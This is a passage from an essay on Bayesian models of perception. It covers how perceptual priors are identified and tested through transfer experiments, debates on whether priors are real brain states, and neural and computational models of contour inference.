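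The reply about frameworks is correct but doesn't answer this objection, which concerns what a successful model reveals. The identification results answer much of it. If noise varies enough and the loss belongs to a known family, two Bayesian models with different priors will usually predict different answers. But a modeller has to design the experiment to tell them apart. Hassan and Hammett's comparison of bright and dim screens, and Rideaux and Welchman's tests with low contrast and jittery stripes, constrained the slow-speed prior more than any further fit to the original illusion could have.

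### Setting optimality aside

In 2017 Sean Tauber and colleagues proposed that modellers stop assuming optimality and infer people's priors from their answers. On this approach, a prior is a psychological quantity that researchers estimate, as they might estimate a person's memory span, rather than derive from the environment. They can then test whether it matches the environment, and a mismatch doesn't count against the model.

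The approach suits Feldman's view that priors are beliefs, but it depends heavily on identifiability. A researcher who fixes the prior by measuring photographs has to estimate only the noise and the loss. Estimating the prior as well requires an experiment that can separate all three. Otherwise, the "data-driven" prior will partly reflect the loss that the researcher assumed.

Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reached a similar recommendation from the opposite direction. In 2018 they reviewed the research on suboptimal perceptual decisions and sorted the failures into eight classes. For example, people set poor criteria for saying "yes", balance speed and accuracy badly, misjudge their own confidence and give cues the wrong weights. They concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build detailed observer models that explain behaviour across many tasks.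 This approach is compatible with Bayesian inference, since a Bayesian observer need not be optimal, but it also allows for observers who never compute a full posterior.

An experiment by Jiwon Yeon and Rahnev suggested that people may be observers of this kind. Participants briefly saw an array of coloured circles and chose the most common colour from either all four colours or just two. Suppose someone thinks the most common colour is green with probability 0.40, white with 0.35, red with 0.15 and blue with 0.10, and the question offers only white and red. An observer who remembers all four probabilities, or the two highest, will choose white. One who remembers only that green seemed most common must guess. Participants' answers best fitted the last of these, as if they had kept only their best hypothesis.

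Lee, Turek and Tanrıkulu (2025), in *Beyond Suboptimality*, suspected that the task had encouraged this. The most common colour was always among the options, so participants had no reason to keep track of the others. A resource-rational observer, who balances accuracy against mental effort, would ignore them. To give participants a reason to track the other colours, Lee and colleagues added questions that left out the most common colour and asked which of two others was more frequent.

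In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues showed thirty students arrays with 16 circles of one colour and 11 of each of the others, so the added questions had no right answer. The model with a single hypothesis still fitted best, but its advantage was too small to count as strong evidence. In two further experiments, success depended more on knowing about all the colours. The model that keeps two hypotheses fitted best in the first of these, and the model that keeps all four fitted best in the second.

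The result weakens the case for a fixed limit on what people can represent. It also makes priors harder to measure, because what a person represents may change with the task. A person might keep only the best hypothesis and guess when it is not among the options. A researcher who fits a full posterior to the answers will then have to account for the guesses, perhaps by overestimating the sensory noise or inferring too flat a prior. An easy task may therefore mislead the researcher about expectations that a harder task would have revealed.

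### Combining what was learned separately

Even a perfectly identified prior could be just a mathematical description of a habit, such as a learned tendency to reduce every reading of a flash by a fifth. In 2009 Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a method, which they called Bayesian transfer, for telling whether a person uses a prior or only has such a habit.

Participants first learn to locate flashes whose positions spread by 10 degrees, with readings that scatter by 5 degrees. They then learn to locate fainter flashes, with readings that scatter by 10 degrees, in a setting where positions spread by, say, 40 degrees. The best weight on the reading there is 0.94. Finally, the faint flashes appear in the setting where positions spread by 10 degrees, where participants have not seen them before.

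An observer who has learned the prior and the noise separately can combine them at once and will give the reading a weight of 0.5, so a reading of 20 degrees produces an estimate of 10. An observer who learned a rule for each situation has no rule for this one. Carrying over the rule from the first setting gives 16 degrees, and the rule for faint flashes gives 18.8. The experimenter has to look at the first few trials and withhold feedback, since practice would eventually teach anyone the right rule. Transfer is a stronger test than a good fit because the model has to predict behaviour in a combination that was not used to fit it.

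Experiments that test whether people carry what they have learned over to new conditions have had mixed results. In 2014 Yoshiyuki Sato and Konrad Kording taught people that a visual cue's reliability depended on its colour. People applied this knowledge when the priors changed, as a Bayesian observer would. In 2020 Reneta Kiryakova and colleagues asked people to find hidden targets using clusters of dots. The centre of each cluster indicated the target's position, less reliably when the dots were more scattered. After participants had learned two priors, the experimenters introduced a more scattered kind of cluster. A Bayesian observer would have relied on it less than on the familiar clusters, but the difference in participants' reliance was not statistically significant. When the experimenters told people that the priors differed in variability, people did give the new clusters less weight,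 though their weights were still far from ideal.

People can therefore transfer what they have learned in some conditions, but not reliably. It is unclear how much this reveals about ordinary seeing, since guessing where a hidden target lies is slow and deliberate, and the scatter of the dots is visible on the screen, unlike noise in the senses. The training by touch, whose effect carried over from shape to lightness, is closer to perception. But that experiment did not pair the new prior with a new level of noise, so it tested only half of the Bayesian prediction.

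### Whether priors are states of the brain

The philosopher Michael Rescorla, who defended Bayesian explanations against Orlandi, is a realist about priors. He argues that when a Bayesian model explains perception well, we have reason to believe that the visual system has states corresponding to the model's priors, just as we have reason to believe in other unobserved things that successful theories rely on. Experiments that alter a prior support his view. If training changes an expectation about light, and the new expectation affects later percepts, it is natural to treat the expectation as a real cause.

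Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued more cautiously in 2012 that Bayesian models are tools for describing and predicting behaviour. A model's success shows that people's answers have a certain pattern, but showing how the pattern arises would take evidence about the brain's mechanisms. Ned Block raised a different doubt in 2018. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, researchers can mistake sensitivity to uncertainty for a representation of uncertainty. People can be sensitive to fog, relying less on what they see in it, without anything in the brain standing for a probability, just as a thermostat responds to temperature without a scale of degrees inside it.

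Griffiths and colleagues defend Bayesian models, but they also doubt that the brain literally uses Bayes' rule. Bowers and Davis had defined a Bayesian algorithm as one that stores priors as probability distributions, estimates likelihoods, and multiplies the two for at least some alternative hypotheses. Griffiths and colleagues suspect that no one believes the brain does this, because exact calculation would be impossible for most real problems. They cite a model in which people remember examples and recall those that resemble what they now see. Someone who remembers ten shaded discs like the present one, eight of which turned out to be bumps, will expect a bump with a probability of about 0.8. The remembered examples serve as the prior and similarity serves as the likelihood, although no step uses a probability.

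An observer of this kind could pass a transfer test if its standard for similarity became looser in noisier conditions. Transfer can therefore be evidence against fixed habits, but it can't show whether the brain stores probabilities, memories or something else. It would still support a modest realism, in which some internal state holds what the observer has learned about scenes and stays the same when the noise changes.

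Brain recordings might narrow the possibilities, but they raise their own identification problem. Haefner (2025), in *Metamers and Mixtures*, points out that testing a Bayesian model against neural activity requires two further hypotheses, about which feature of the scene a group of neurons represents and how those neurons encode beliefs about it. A test may fail because one of these hypotheses is wrong, even if the model of perception is right.

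Illusions help because what the observer infers differs from what is in the image. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, reviews the methods and argues that neuroscientists have mostly asked how faithfully neurons record the stimulus. For a plain striped pattern, the answer is the same as if they had asked how well neurons infer the cause of the stimulus. The answers differ only when the observer has uneven expectations and the image is ambiguous, as with illusory contours, which are edges that people see where the image has none.

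In inference decoding, researchers train a program to recognise real edges from the activity of a population of neurons, then test it on activity recorded while the animal looks at illusory edges. They also train it on illusory edges and test it on real ones. If the program succeeds in both directions, the neurons represent inferred and real edges in much the same way. This would be evidence that the brain fills in missing information at that stage, and the timing could help show whether the signal comes from later stages. Success in both directions would not show that a prior was responsible, because Orlandi could attribute the same activity to a bias built into the connections. Shin also treats the percept as the posterior itself, leaving out the loss function, so activity that matched the percept could reflect any of the combinations of prior and loss that behaviour cannot separate.

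A computer model gives a more definite idea of what a prior in the brain might look like. In *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026) simulated the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Each unit stands for a small feature of the image, such as an edge at a certain place and angle. The network settles on a pattern of activity that balances reproducing the image, which corresponds to the likelihood, with being a likely combination of features, which corresponds to the prior. The prior is a table of connections between pairs of units.

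The network learned its connections by removing noise from greyscale photographs of natural scenes. Units for edges that lie along the same line came to excite one another, through sideways connections similar to those between neurons in the visual cortex. The model restored long contours in very noisy images much better than a version without these connections. On this view, the prior for continuous contours is a physical set of connections, and it needs no separate list of probabilities.

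The model also keeps the prior separate from the noise. It uses the same connections at all noise levels, and a separate function adjusts their strength, which is the arrangement a transfer test is designed to detect. If connections in the brain work this way, their influence on neighbouring neurons should grow as an image becomes noisier. Yun and colleagues offer the model as a source of such predictions and have not tested it with recordings. The model is also given the noise level, which a brain would have to estimate.
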